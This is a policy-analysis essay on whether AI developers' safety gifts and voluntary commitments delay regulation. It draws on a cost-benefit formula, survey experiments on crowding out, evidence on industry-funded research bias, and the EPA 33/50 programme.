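Companies can also stop giving once the threatened regulation is imposed, as Tofel thinks happened with Google's news funding. Gifts made under political pressure are most reliable while the outcome is undecided, which makes them an awkward way to fund a research programme that needs ten years.

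### A formula for gains and delays

The models explain why delay might occur but not whether a particular gift is worth it. A simple formula makes the trade-off explicit:

net value = *a* × *r* × *G* − *T* × *B*.

*G* is the size of the gift, *a* is its additionality, and *r* is the social benefit of each additional dollar. *T* is the number of years the gift is expected to delay a binding rule, and *B* is the net benefit the rule would bring each year.

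These figures are illustrative, not estimates of any real programme. If *G* is $130 million, *a* is 0.7 and *r* is 5, the gift yields $455 million of benefit. Delaying the rule would cancel that benefit after about 12 weeks if the rule would be worth $2 billion a year, or after about 2.3 years if it would be worth $200 million a year.

| Assumptions | Benefit of the gift | Break-even delay if *B* is $2 billion | Break-even delay if *B* is $200 million |
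|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.7, *r* = 5 | $455 million | 12 weeks | 2.3 years |
| *a* = 0.2, *r* = 5 | $130 million | 3.4 weeks | 8 months |
| *a* = 0.7, *r* = 1 | $91 million | 2.4 weeks | 5.5 months |

*T* is the expected delay in years, so even a small chance of a long delay raises it. If a gift has a 10 per cent chance of delaying the $2 billion-a-year rule by two years, *T* is 0.2 and the expected cost is $400 million, which leaves $55 million of the original $455 million. If the rule was never going to pass, *T* is zero. Much of the disagreement between supporters and critics of industry funding could be about the value of *T*, which is the hardest of the five quantities to observe. Crowding out can also reduce *a* to zero or below.

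*T* is negative when the funded work brings a rule forward. If the gift pays for research that lets legislators pass the $2 billion rule three months sooner, the earlier passage adds another $500 million, and the gift's net value rises to $955 million.

A company may even want stricter regulation. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò 2008) describes a government that does not know how much a cleaner technology costs. A company that can use the technology more cheaply than its competitors does more than the law requires, which shows the government that compliance is affordable. The government then tightens the rules, which hurts the competitors more than the company. The American DNA suppliers that endorsed a screening law may have a similar interest, though their support could still make everyone safer.

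The formula counts the public's loss from a late rule, but it leaves out several things that could change the answer, including the loss from a permanently weaker rule. If a gift led legislators to drop provisions worth a tenth of the rule's $2 billion annual value, the public would lose $200 million a year for as long as the weaker rule stood, which would cancel the $455 million benefit in about 2.3 years.

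The formula also assumes that the funded research is unbiased. If the research understates a danger, legislators will underestimate *B*, and so will anyone who uses the formula to defend the gift.

The calculation also omits irreversible harm. Multiplying *T* by *B* treats every year of delay as equally harmful and lets later gains make up for earlier losses, but no later gain can make up for a pandemic that a rule would have prevented. Even without a catastrophe, each year of delay may do more harm than the last as AI models improve. If *B* starts at $200 million and doubles in the second year, the gift breaks even at about 1.6 years of delay instead of 2.3.

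Finally, the rule might be a bad one, in which case *B* is negative and delaying the rule is a benefit. Critics therefore should not assume that every forestalled rule was worth having. But companies cannot claim credit whenever a badly designed bill fails, because they may have contributed to its flaws. De Bettignies and Robinson describe settings in which firms profit from lobbying for inefficient rules and then from being good citizens where the rules fall short.

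## Experiments on whether voluntary action reduces demand for regulation

The expected delay, *T*, depends partly on whether people stop demanding a rule once companies act. Political scientists and psychologists have tested this with survey experiments, in which they give randomly assigned groups different information and compare their answers. Because the groups are random, a large difference between them probably comes from the information.

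### Promises from half an industry or all of it

Stanford researchers Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran the best-known of these experiments for *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They surveyed voters, government officials, and activists reached through the bird-conservation group Audubon. The study of officials was also a pilot for CivicPulse, a survey panel of local officials.

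In the experiments Malhotra (2019) describes, people first said how strongly they supported a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about a voluntary programme and answered the same question again. Depending on the version, companies in the programme promised containers with 70 per cent recycled content, which the researchers call a deep commitment, or 30 per cent, a shallow one. Either every company in the industry took part or only half did.

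Modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek the strict rule, and the effect was strongest when every company joined. The 2017 working-paper version of *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reported an effect only when nearly all companies took part.

The researchers also simulated how often supporters of regulation would win. They won in 68 per cent of cases without voluntary action, 16 per cent if the whole industry made a shallow commitment, and 4 per cent if it made a deep one. Malhotra's sentence about the remaining scenarios is muddled, but it seems to mean that programmes covering half the industry lowered the 68 per cent figure only slightly.

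A shallow promise therefore gave the companies about four fifths of the political protection that a deep one did. In the packaging example, it required less than half the recycled content. Participation mattered more than it would have if people cared only about the total amount of plastic. Suppose all the companies are the same size and those outside the programme use no recycled material. A deep commitment by half of them brings the industry's average recycled content to 35 per cent, while a shallow commitment by all of them brings it to 30. People found the second programme much more reassuring, although it achieves slightly less.

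Malhotra suggests that a programme with full membership looks like a true substitute for a law, since a law would also cover everyone. Judging a promise by how many developers join is sensible for some AI risks, because a single careless developer can release the kind of dangerous model that all the others held back. But full membership doesn't show how much the members promised. Nearly all the leading American developers signed the White House Accord, so it has the broad membership that people in these experiments found reassuring, regardless of how much it commits them to do.

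Malhotra concludes that industry-wide greenwashing may work, and that outside auditors should therefore check what companies do and tell the public. But participants in the experiment already knew that the shallow promise was for only 30 per cent, so audits would probably help more by catching companies that break their promises than by pointing out that the promises are small.

The simulated percentages are not forecasts of real political disputes. They are based on answers people gave a few minutes apart, and someone asked the same question twice may guess that the researcher expects a change. In a real dispute, campaigners would also tell the public that 30 per cent was too little.

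### When a company's example helps a law

Voluntary action could also increase demand for regulation. If a large restaurant chain stops buying eggs from caged hens, its customers may decide that cages are a serious problem and that farmers can manage without them. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility* uses McDonald's as an example to examine whether such a decision makes customers more or less willing to support a legal ban.

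Dana and Nadler (2019) tested whether voluntary corporate action lowers or raises support for regulation in two studies, reported in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*. They found that announcing a change in corporate practice can increase support for a law requiring it, although the effect depends on a person's politics. They suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements in their own information campaigns.

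This result may not contradict the Stanford one, because the two teams asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies were already doing. Malhotra and his co-authors asked about rules that went well beyond the voluntary programme, such as a packaging ban when companies had offered recycled content. A voluntary step may build support for an equally strict law but weaken support for a stricter one.

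Suppose most AI developers promise to test whether their models can help someone make biological weapons. If Dana and Nadler's result applies to AI, the promise would make it easier to pass a law requiring those tests. If the Stanford result applies too, the promise would make it harder to pass a law that also let a regulator block models that failed. Whether the promise helped or hurt would then depend on how much of the protection came from the power to block.

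### Swiss voters and companies' conduct abroad

*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2020) reports an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,564 people in Switzerland. The researchers asked about a real referendum proposal, the Responsible Business Initiative, which would have required Swiss companies to respect human rights and environmental standards abroad and made them liable in Swiss courts for damage there. About 60 per cent of participants initially supported state intervention. Hearing about voluntary action by companies reduced that support, but only credible initiatives reduced it substantially.

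*What does the public think about corporate responsibility?* (2019) reports on the team's November 2018 survey about the initiative, in which 60 per cent said they would vote yes. The researchers predicted that this figure would fall to between 50 and 55 per cent if companies took strong voluntary measures.

A fall of five to ten points is much smaller than the collapse in the Stanford simulations and left a majority in favour, but it can decide a close vote. More than half of the people surveyed thought companies' voluntary measures abroad were insufficient, which may be why good news about companies did not reduce their support further.

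The Swiss emphasis on credibility is consistent with the Stanford finding that shallow promises can work. A small promise can still be believable, and may even be easier to believe than a large one because companies can obviously afford to keep it.

### What happens after an accusation of greenwashing

If promises reduce demand for regulation, exposing empty promises should restore it. In *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, Kolcava (2022) tested this on 2,112 Swiss adults in late 2019. Some answered questions about disposable plastic in shops and others about emissions from imported cars.

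One group read a neutral description of a parliamentary procedure, and another read the industry's account of its efforts. In the plastics version, retailers promised to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes (almost 5 per cent of Swiss household plastic waste) by the end of 2020. The remaining participants read the same account followed by what looked like a magazine article accusing the companies of misleading customers. The article argued, for example, that disposable paper products are no better for the environment than plastic ones.

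People who read the accusation rated the voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale than the neutral group did. They were also 0.48 points more inclined to say that protecting the environment was not in the companies' interest.

Their views on policy barely changed. The accusation had no clear effect on support for a law that would drastically reduce use of the products. Support for making companies publish reports was 0.16 points higher than among people who had read only the industry's account, but chance could plausibly explain a gap that small.

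These averages combine political groups that responded differently. On the left, and among people who cared most about the environment, the industry's account lowered support for regulation, and the accusation did not raise it above the neutral group's level. On the right, and among people who cared less, even the industry's account seemed to raise support slightly, though this could be chance. The accusation raised it further, in some cases by a statistically significant amount. Kolcava could not assign people their politics at random, so another difference between the groups might explain the pattern.

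If the pattern is real, it is a problem for critics of voluntary action, because companies' promises would reassure the people most likely to campaign for a law, and exposing the promises would at best restore those people's original support for one. Kolcava concludes that broad shifts in public opinion are unlikely to keep companies honest and that organised petitions and campaigns matter more.

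However, support for regulating disposable plastic was already high, and Kolcava suggests it may have had little room to rise. Opinion on a less familiar subject could shift more. In the car version, where initial support for regulation was lower, the accusation raised support for compulsory reports by 0.27 points compared with the industry's account alone.

### Small personal steps and larger policies

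In related experiments, Werfel (2017, *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*) found that saving energy at home can weaken support for government action because people feel they have made enough progress. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) found that support for a carbon tax fell when people could also choose a small policy that enrolled households in green energy unless they opted out. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the small policy would achieve and made the tax seem less costly.

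Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown (2022), in *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support for national climate change policy*, studied owners of small rural properties in New Zealand (1,846 of them, according to Landcare Research, a NewZealand research institute). Owners who first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste at home were less supportive of climate policy than those who did not. Reading this was less likely to reduce support for policies to protect wildlife, such as pest control. A sense of having done one's part therefore seems to weaken support mainly for policies on the same problem.

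Other researchers have found much less of this effect. *Moderating spillover*, a Princeton paper, reports that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only under particular conditions, one of which was that the policy's costs seemed to fall on individuals rather than industry. This gives some reason to doubt that the effect extends to AI regulation, whose costs would fall first on companies. Companies could still try to persuade people that users would end up paying.

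How a small step is presented may also matter. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) reviews the evidence and recommends describing each action as a step towards a larger goal. A company would be following that advice if it called its safety grants a stopgap until legislators acted, but not if it called them proof that the industry can regulate itself.

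### Why voluntary action might change people's minds

People might want less regulation after a company acts because the problem seems closer to being solved, because they trust the company more, or because a rule now seems to cost a lot for what it would add. Kolcava sets out a simple framework that includes all of these:

*R* = *R*(*P*(*L*), *M*(*L*)).

The more people think companies are already doing for the environment, the less they demand more regulation, for two reasons. They expect further government policy to do less good, because companies have already dealt with part of the problem. They also expect additional environmental action to cost more, because companies have presumably made the cheap improvements first.

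Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would prevent $60 million of harm a year at a cost of $40 million. Preventing half of that harm would cost $8 million, and preventing the other half would cost $32 million. If companies voluntarily prevent the cheaper half, the law would add only $30 million of benefit at a cost of $32 million. A voter who had supported the law would then be right to oppose it.

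A fall in support for regulation therefore doesn't always mean that companies have fooled the public, though it can if people overestimate what companies have done. Survey experiments usually can't distinguish these cases because they measure what people want, not whether the law would still be worth having.

In Kolcava's framework, *L* depends partly on trust. Most people cannot check what a company has achieved, so they look for clues, such as whether the company would profit from doing what it says. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a visible reward makes a good deed less admirable. But a reward can also make a company's promise easier to believe, since people expect companies to do what is profitable.

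*Greening the Economy through Voluntary Private Sector Initiatives or Government Regulation?* (Kolcava and Bernauer, 2021) found a similar connection in a survey of 1,677 Swiss adults. People who thought companies become greener voluntarily because it helps them compete were more likely to see business and government as partners. Those who thought companies act only under pressure were more likely to see business as an obstacle to government policy. Because this was a survey and not an experiment, people's views of business and government may have shaped their beliefs about companies' motives, rather than the reverse.

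The greenwashing experiment offers some support for the role of cost. People who read that car importers were exaggerating their efforts rated the expected cost of regulation to consumers 0.31 points lower. The framework predicts this if people conclude that importers still have cheap improvements to make. However, the accusation sharply lowered people's opinion of what companies had achieved without much changing which policies people supported. Opinions about companies are probably only one of several influences on support for a law, and often not the most important.

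### From packaging to AI companies' gifts

No published survey experiment appears to have tested whether AI developers' safety commitments or gifts change support for AI regulation, so applying the existing results to AI involves some guesswork. Most of those results concern environmental problems that people had heard about for years, such as plastic waste. Fewer people have settled views on how to test an AI model, so a company's promise, or an accusation that the promise was empty, might sway opinion more.

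The promises in these experiments were also about the companies' own conduct, not gifts to others. An AI developer's gift to repair a hospital's software should do less than such a promise to make a law on training AI models seem unnecessary, but it may do just as much to make the developer seem trustworthy. The gift might even draw attention to the danger, as Dana and Nadler's competing hypothesis would suggest.

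Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether voluntary action reduces demand for regulation. They could tell one group about a developer's gift to hospitals, another about a promise to test its models, a third about both, and a fourth about neither, then ask everyone whether they support compulsory testing. Half of each group could also read a critic's reply, and the researchers could ask everyone again a month later to see whether any effect lasted. Including legislators' staff would help, because politicians do not simply follow opinion polls.

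Companies' promises need not make people reject government involvement altogether. NRP 73 (2021), the Swiss research programme behind several of these surveys, reports that citizens were willing to give policymakers substantial powers alongside voluntary action, including public reporting and early triggers for regulation. People also supported political rewards for companies that took voluntary environmental action, so a company could gain goodwill while the public still wanted regulation as a fallback.

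Even a reliable estimate of lost support has to be converted into a delay. Suppose a bill has a 25 per cent chance of passing each year, and a developer's gifts reduce public support enough to lower that chance to 20 per cent. The average wait rises from four years to five, so *T* is one year. That delay costs less than half of the $455 million benefit in the earlier example if the rule is worth $200 million a year, but more than four times that benefit if the rule is worth $2 billion a year.

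## How industry funding changes research findings and research topics

People need research into a harm to judge how much a rule would help, or how much of the harm a voluntary promise leaves unaddressed. Industry funding can distort that research in two ways. The funding effect is the tendency of industry-funded studies to reach conclusions that suit the funder. The agenda effect is the tendency of industry funding to change which questions researchers study. A soft-drink company would create a funding effect if it paid for a study that wrongly concluded that sugar doesn't cause weight gain. It would create an agenda effect if it paid for so many sound studies of exercise that few researchers were left to study sugar.

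### Findings that suit the sponsor

The best evidence on the funding effect comes from medicine, where companies and public bodies test similar products and most trial reports declare who paid. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021).

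The review reports its results as risk ratios. A ratio of 1 would mean that sponsored and other studies produced a result equally often.

| Result | Risk ratio | 95 per cent confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product found effective | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable finding on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
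| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusion agrees with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies found a product effective, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to support any conclusion, although harm is what an AI regulator would most want to know about.

Sponsored studies did as well as the others at randomly assigning patients to treatments, following them up and reporting the outcomes they had measured. They did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received the treatment. Lundh and colleagues therefore concluded that the bias comes from something the standard quality checks miss.

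Sponsors may influence findings through their choice of comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* (Akl and Khamis, 2019) describes an overview of clinical trials in which most industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Even a flawless trial of this kind would not show whether a competitor's drug works better. Companies can also leave unfavourable studies unpublished. The last row of the table suggests that sponsored studies more often have conclusions that their results do not support.

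The review cannot rule out an innocent explanation. A company that has already spent years on a drug will pay for a large trial only if it expects the drug to work, so its trials should succeed more often than average.

Clinical trials funded partly by industry seem to favour the sponsor somewhat less often than those funded entirely by industry. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) examined 409 heavily cited trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of the trials funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. The odds ratio is 2.9, which makes the gap seem larger than it is.

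The funding effect is less certain outside medicine. Akl and Khamis cite a review of nutrition studies that found a risk ratio of 1.31 for favourable conclusions, but the confidence interval just includes 1. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites another estimate, that industry-funded nutrition studies report only 3.2 per cent more positive findings. The Academy of Nutrition Sciences argues in *Nature of the evidence base and approaches to guide nutrition interventions* (2024) that studies sponsored by the food industry are not necessarily more biased, though it accepts that sponsorship has biased conclusions about artificially sweetened drinks and weight.

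The evidence from alcohol research is also mixed. *The 'snowball effect'* (Mitchell and McCambridge, 2021) cites a study of research on alcohol and heart disease that found evidence of a funding effect only for stroke. The paper also describes a $100 million trial of moderate drinking that got two thirds of its money from five alcohol companies. A review by the US National Institutes of Health found the design biased, and the trial ended in 2018.

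### Stricter tests for harms than for benefits

Technology companies can influence findings through statistical choices that are each defensible. In a 2025 paper on technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example involving p-values from Meta, which owns Facebook. A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.

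Meta published internal research on whether its platform improved well-being, and accepted results with a p-value below 0.1. Research collaborations that looked for harmful effects on the 2020 American election used a stricter standard. In one of these experiments, people who left the platform were 2.6 per cent less likely to vote for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised the p-value to 0.076, so the researchers reported no significant effect, although the result would have met the threshold used in the well-being research.

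The correction was good practice, because someone who tests 20 outcomes at the 0.05 level should expect one to look significant by luck. But the harms failed a stricter test than the one the benefits passed, so a reader who compares the two kinds of study could check every calculation in both and still come away with too favourable a picture. A few examples from one company cannot show how common this is.

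### Sound studies of convenient questions

Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 articles on how companies influence research topics in fields such as food, drugs, tobacco and mining. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises the results. Nineteen of the articles showed that industry tends to favour research on things it can sell. For example, drug companies fund research on drugs and devices that could earn a lot. Food companies fund more research on single nutrients, which they can add to products and advertise, than on whole diets.

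Seven articles used internal company documents, which are better evidence of intent. They describe companies setting research agendas that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits, then spreading those agendas through conferences and joint committees. The other ten collected researchers' views on industry's role, which tended to match whether the researchers took industry money.

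Fabbri's team also traced 204 papers from projects that Coca-Cola and a Mars research centre had funded. About 40 per cent dealt with physical activity and about 10 per cent with highly processed food. Only 47 papers studied something the sponsor sold, and 33 of those reached a favourable conclusion. Most of the research could therefore have suited the companies without any bias in its findings. But the team had no comparison group of independent papers, so it could not measure how far the companies' choices of topic differed from everyone else's.

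One study that did have a comparison group, Fabbri, Chartres and Bero's *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, sorted 121 long-term studies of diet and obesity by topic and funder. The topics did not differ significantly between funders, though undisclosed industry money could have hidden a difference. Scholars also disagree about whether commercial ties have shifted academic research in general. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out that much of the evidence comes from surveys and interviews, in which researchers may overlook influences on their own choices.

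### How honest researchers can produce a biased field

Industrial selection, in which a company funds researchers who already suit it, can change both research findings and research topics at once. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, illustrate this with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Doctors believed that an irregular heartbeat set off most heart attacks, so they expected suppressing it to save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and tested the drugs by counting deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks.

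Drug companies funded both Morganroth and Winkle. Companies cancelled Winkle's contracts when he found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. Morganroth, whose views suited the companies and did not change, published a great deal and chaired an industry conference on how the government should evaluate the drugs. Measuring heartbeats became the normal method, even among researchers without company money. In 1989, a large trial that counted deaths reported that the drugs greatly increased the risk of dying. By then, they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

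An example with invented numbers shows how industry funding can change findings without anyone being dishonest. Suppose half of patients do well without a drug. Ten researchers can each study 75 treated patients a year. Six use a strict measure, by which 45 per cent of treated patients do well, and four use a lenient one, by which 55 per cent do. Pooling all 750 patients gives a success rate of 49 per cent, so the field correctly concludes that the drug does not help.

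Now a company gives each of the four lenient researchers enough money to study 100 more patients. Nobody changes a method or hides a result, but the field has 700 patients assessed with the lenient measure and 450 with the strict one. The pooled success rate rises to 51 per cent, so the drug appears to work. If new researchers learn their methods from existing ones in proportion to how much research each does, the error persists after the grants end, because the share who learn the lenient measure rises from 40 to 61 per cent.

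Holman and Bruner ran a fuller version as a computer simulation with 20 researchers who update their beliefs rationally and pay no attention to who funds them. Even modest company funding made the group much less likely to settle on the better treatment. The effect disappeared if all the researchers started with the same method, because the company could then no longer select researchers by method.

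Public money can make this worse, because a funder that rewards the most productive researchers will favour those the company has made productive. In the simulation, this merit-based policy gave the company's preferred methods a second advantage. The field became more accurate when the public funder ignored company-funded work in judging applicants. In the example with ten researchers, a public funder would have to pay for 250 more patients on the strict measure to bring the pooled result back to 50 per cent.

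The usual protections do little against industrial selection, in which funders help some researchers' careers along without changing their opinions. A right to publish protects researchers from censorship, but that doesn't help when there is nothing the funder wants to censor. Mitchell and McCambridge interviewed seven alcohol researchers who had taken industry money early in their careers. All seven said that the funders never interfered with the research. But the first grant led to more industry grants and to invitations, and five of the seven went on to advise industry bodies. One said that without an early industry grant, "my career would have looked very different". Seven interviews cannot establish how common this is, but the accounts are consistent with industrial selection.

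### Industry ties in social media research

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed count of industry ties in a technology field. It covers 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. The researchers counted a tie if, within the three to five years covered by the journal's disclosure rules, an author had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from one of them, or collaborated with their staff.

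By this measure, 49 per cent of the papers had a tie, but readers could identify a tie from the published paper in only 20 per cent. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had a tie that the journal's rules covered.

Only 21 per cent of authors had ties to companies. The researchers added up the years in which each author received funding from a company or collaborated with it, and the top 10 per cent of authors accounted for 79 per cent of the total. Authors with six or more of these papers almost always had a tie. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but companies may also simply seek out researchers who are already prominent.

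Of the 80 academic editors the team identified, 34 per cent also had at least one industry tie. Editors with current ties handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of the published papers disclosed this. About 11 per cent of the papers that industry-tied editors handled were by their own recent co-authors, while the team found no independent editor who had handled a recent co-author's paper. The team estimated the ties of anonymous reviewers from the few who gave their names, and concluded that only about one paper in five had no industry ties among its authors, editors or reviewers.

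That estimate depends on a broad definition. Writing a paper with a Microsoft employee counts as a tie even if the researcher's next paper is about Facebook, and collaboration was more common than funding. But the team also missed much of the funding. Public records revealed only 14 per cent of the years in which companies had funded the editors whose CVs it checked. Ties are hard to avoid, even for the team itself. It disclosed that one author had been on a Meta grant, without receiving money from it, and that two belong to a research centre that has had Microsoft funding.

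Papers with industry ties got about twice as much attention as the others, including in policy documents and the news. They were especially common in research on how people share misinformation, much of which tests why users pass on false headlines, and scarce in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to trace harm to product design. Legislators who read the best-known work would therefore learn more about users' carelessness than about the systems that select what users see.

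Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot explain why. Companies might change what researchers study, or they might choose researchers who already study convenient subjects. Either way, someone deciding how to regulate a platform lacks the same evidence. The distinction matters more to a university, which could protect its staff from pressure without affecting which researchers companies choose.

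### Company money and AI research

The evidence on AI is thinner. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. Companies funded about 10 per cent of them, and public or non-profit bodies funded about half. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit money and 10 for papers with no declared funding. Company-funded work is therefore more visible than its share of papers suggests, although the statistical link between funding and citations was weak.

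The same paper gives only slight support for an agenda effect. Company-funded papers drew 77 per cent of their citations from their ten most common fields, compared with 75 and 72 per cent for the other two groups. Its title also describes company-funded research as more insular. Company-funded papers cite each other more than other papers cite them, but publicly funded and unfunded papers favour citations within their own group even more strongly. The data also stop in 2022, before most of the growth in AI safety research.

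*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on work done before a model's release, such as training it to behave as intended and testing it in the laboratory, and largely left research on bias in models' outputs to the universities.

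Only 4 per cent of the company papers and 6 per cent of the university papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when models are in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and errors in medicine or finance. The company figure may reflect an agenda effect, since findings about released products can lead to lawsuits, but company incentives can't be the whole explanation when the university figure is also low. University researchers may neglect these problems because they cannot see how people use the models. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the documents in which developers report safety tests of particular models, and searched only titles and abstracts for the high-stakes topics.

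Their study mainly covers research by companies' own staff, with little on grants to outsiders. For university work, Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that 59 per cent of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Such ties are common, but nobody has yet compared the conclusions of industry-funded and independent AI safety studies on the scale of the medical review.

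### What only companies can supply

Without industry, researchers would also lose resources they need. The company that runs a chatbot has the best record of how people use it. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes AI research moving to private laboratories with data, computing power and engineers that universities cannot match. In Canada, the law makes cannabis researchers depend on industry. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* (Grundy, Imahori and colleagues, 2023) explains that scientists cannot use cannabis from a shop in clinical trials, so they have to get it from a producer.

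This is a good argument for working with companies, but it doesn't make the results more reliable. A company that controls the data can decide which questions anyone is able to answer, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. The company could address these problems by giving data to researchers it did not choose, as Strauss and colleagues recommend.

Some in nutrition research also argue that there is often no other money. In Scientific American's *Food-Industry-Backed Research Gives Results Funders Want, New Analysis Shows*, Davis, from a nutrition journal, says American government support for the field has been flat for decades. Sacks, another researcher in the article, suggests pooling the industry's money and having an independent body distribute it. Davis agrees this would be ideal but says it is not readily available. Pooling would also address industrial selection, because companies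 would no longer choose the researchers.

A field with a skewed research agenda can still produce widely useful tools. For example, Meta created PyTorch, which is one of the most popular tools for building AI systems. It performs the same calculations for a university researcher studying the harms of Instagram as it does for Meta's own staff.

### Research on harm and research on defences

Bias does more damage in studies of whether a product is harmful than in research that produces a defence other people can test. For example, an independent tester can send DNA-screening software 200 orders, with 20 dangerous sequences hidden among them, and count how many it catches. The result doesn't depend on who paid for the software, and the next buyer can repeat the test. The company also has a reason to make the software work, since a public failure would put off buyers.

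A study that finds no harm is much harder to check. The product may be safe, or the researchers may have looked in the wrong place, for too short a time or with too strict a threshold. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that in many social media experiments, researchers ask people to leave a platform for a few weeks. Depression or polarisation that built up over years may not disappear that quickly, so even honest researchers can miss the harm.

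The error can be large enough to change a decision. Suppose a regulator thinks there is an even chance that a product is harmful. A good study would detect real harm 80 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. If it finds nothing, the chance of harm falls to about 17 per cent. If the company instead chose a design that detects real harm only 40 per cent of the time, with the same false alarm rate, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 39 per cent. A regulator who mistakes this study for a good one will underestimate the chance of harm by more than half.

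If the rule is worth $2 billion a year when the harm is real and nothing otherwise, the regulator will value it at about $350 million a year instead of $775 million. The gift in the earlier example, which brought $455 million of benefit, would then seem to make up for a delay of almost 16 months, when it would really make up for only seven.

Defences are safer to fund this way only if the tests measure the outcome that matters. The heart drugs were a kind of defence, and they passed repeated tests because those tests measured heartbeats. A trial that counted deaths corrected the field, even though many industry-funded researchers helped to lead it.

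Technology companies have made similar choices. Twitter, now X, studied whether user-written fact-checking notes slowed the spread of false posts. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the company measured sharing only after a note appeared and found a meaningful drop, but most of the sharing had happened by then. Facebook employees reported a large fall in hate speech after the platform banned several important accounts at once. Hate speech had surged during protests in 2020 and was falling on every platform, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

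A test also cannot show that a defence was the right one to build. Google, Facebook and Twitter all supported research on labels and prompts that discourage users from sharing falsehoods. Some of these may work well, but that would not show whether changing the platform's design would have worked better. The agenda effect therefore applies to defences even where the funding effect is easy to catch.

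Some AI safety research is easier for outsiders to check than other work in the field. A developer might pay a university to build a monitor that catches AI agents misbehaving, and also to study whether its chatbot makes lonely people more dependent on it. Outsiders can test the monitor by planting misbehaviour and seeing whether it is caught. To check the study, they would need years of conversations that only the developer has and a comparable group of people who never used the chatbot. The same concern applies to tests of whether a model is too dangerous to release, so independence matters more for AI evaluators than for people who repair software.

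## Statistical studies of voluntary programmes and corporate giving

Testing one defence is easier than finding out whether an industry's voluntary effort as a whole has reduced harm, which requires years of figures on companies that did and did not volunteer. Such figures exist for chemical pollution in the United States, where factories have had to report their toxic releases since the late 1980s. Tax and lobbying records help answer a separate question: whether officials treat companies more leniently because they volunteer or give.

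### What the 33/50 programme achieved

Under its 33/50 programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies in 1991 to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, report that the agency invited 10,167 companies and that 1,294 joined. Those that joined had produced 59 per cent of the releases in 1990. Each had to file a plan, but the EPA could not enforce it. The agency also measured progress from 1988, so cuts from before the programme counted towards the targets.

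In the raw figures, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by about 52 per cent between 1990 and 1996, compared with 25 per cent for the other chemicals that companies had to report. An international treaty was already phasing out two of the 17, but without those two the fall was still 45 per cent. Participants cut their releases by 59 per cent and non-participants by 43 per cent.

If participants had done no better than non-participants, releases would still have fallen by 43 per cent, so the gap between the two groups accounts for less than a fifth of the total fall.

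The programme may not have caused even that gap, because companies chose whether to join. For example, two factories might each release 100 tonnes of pollution a year. One owner has already ordered equipment that will cut this to 60 tonnes, and joins because the promise requires no extra work. The other has no such plans, stays out and gets down to 80 tonnes. Simply comparing them would suggest that the programme cut pollution by 20 tonnes, when it had no effect. This selection problem affects every study of a programme that companies join by choice. It can also hide a real effect, for example if the companies that join are the ones that find pollution hardest to cut.

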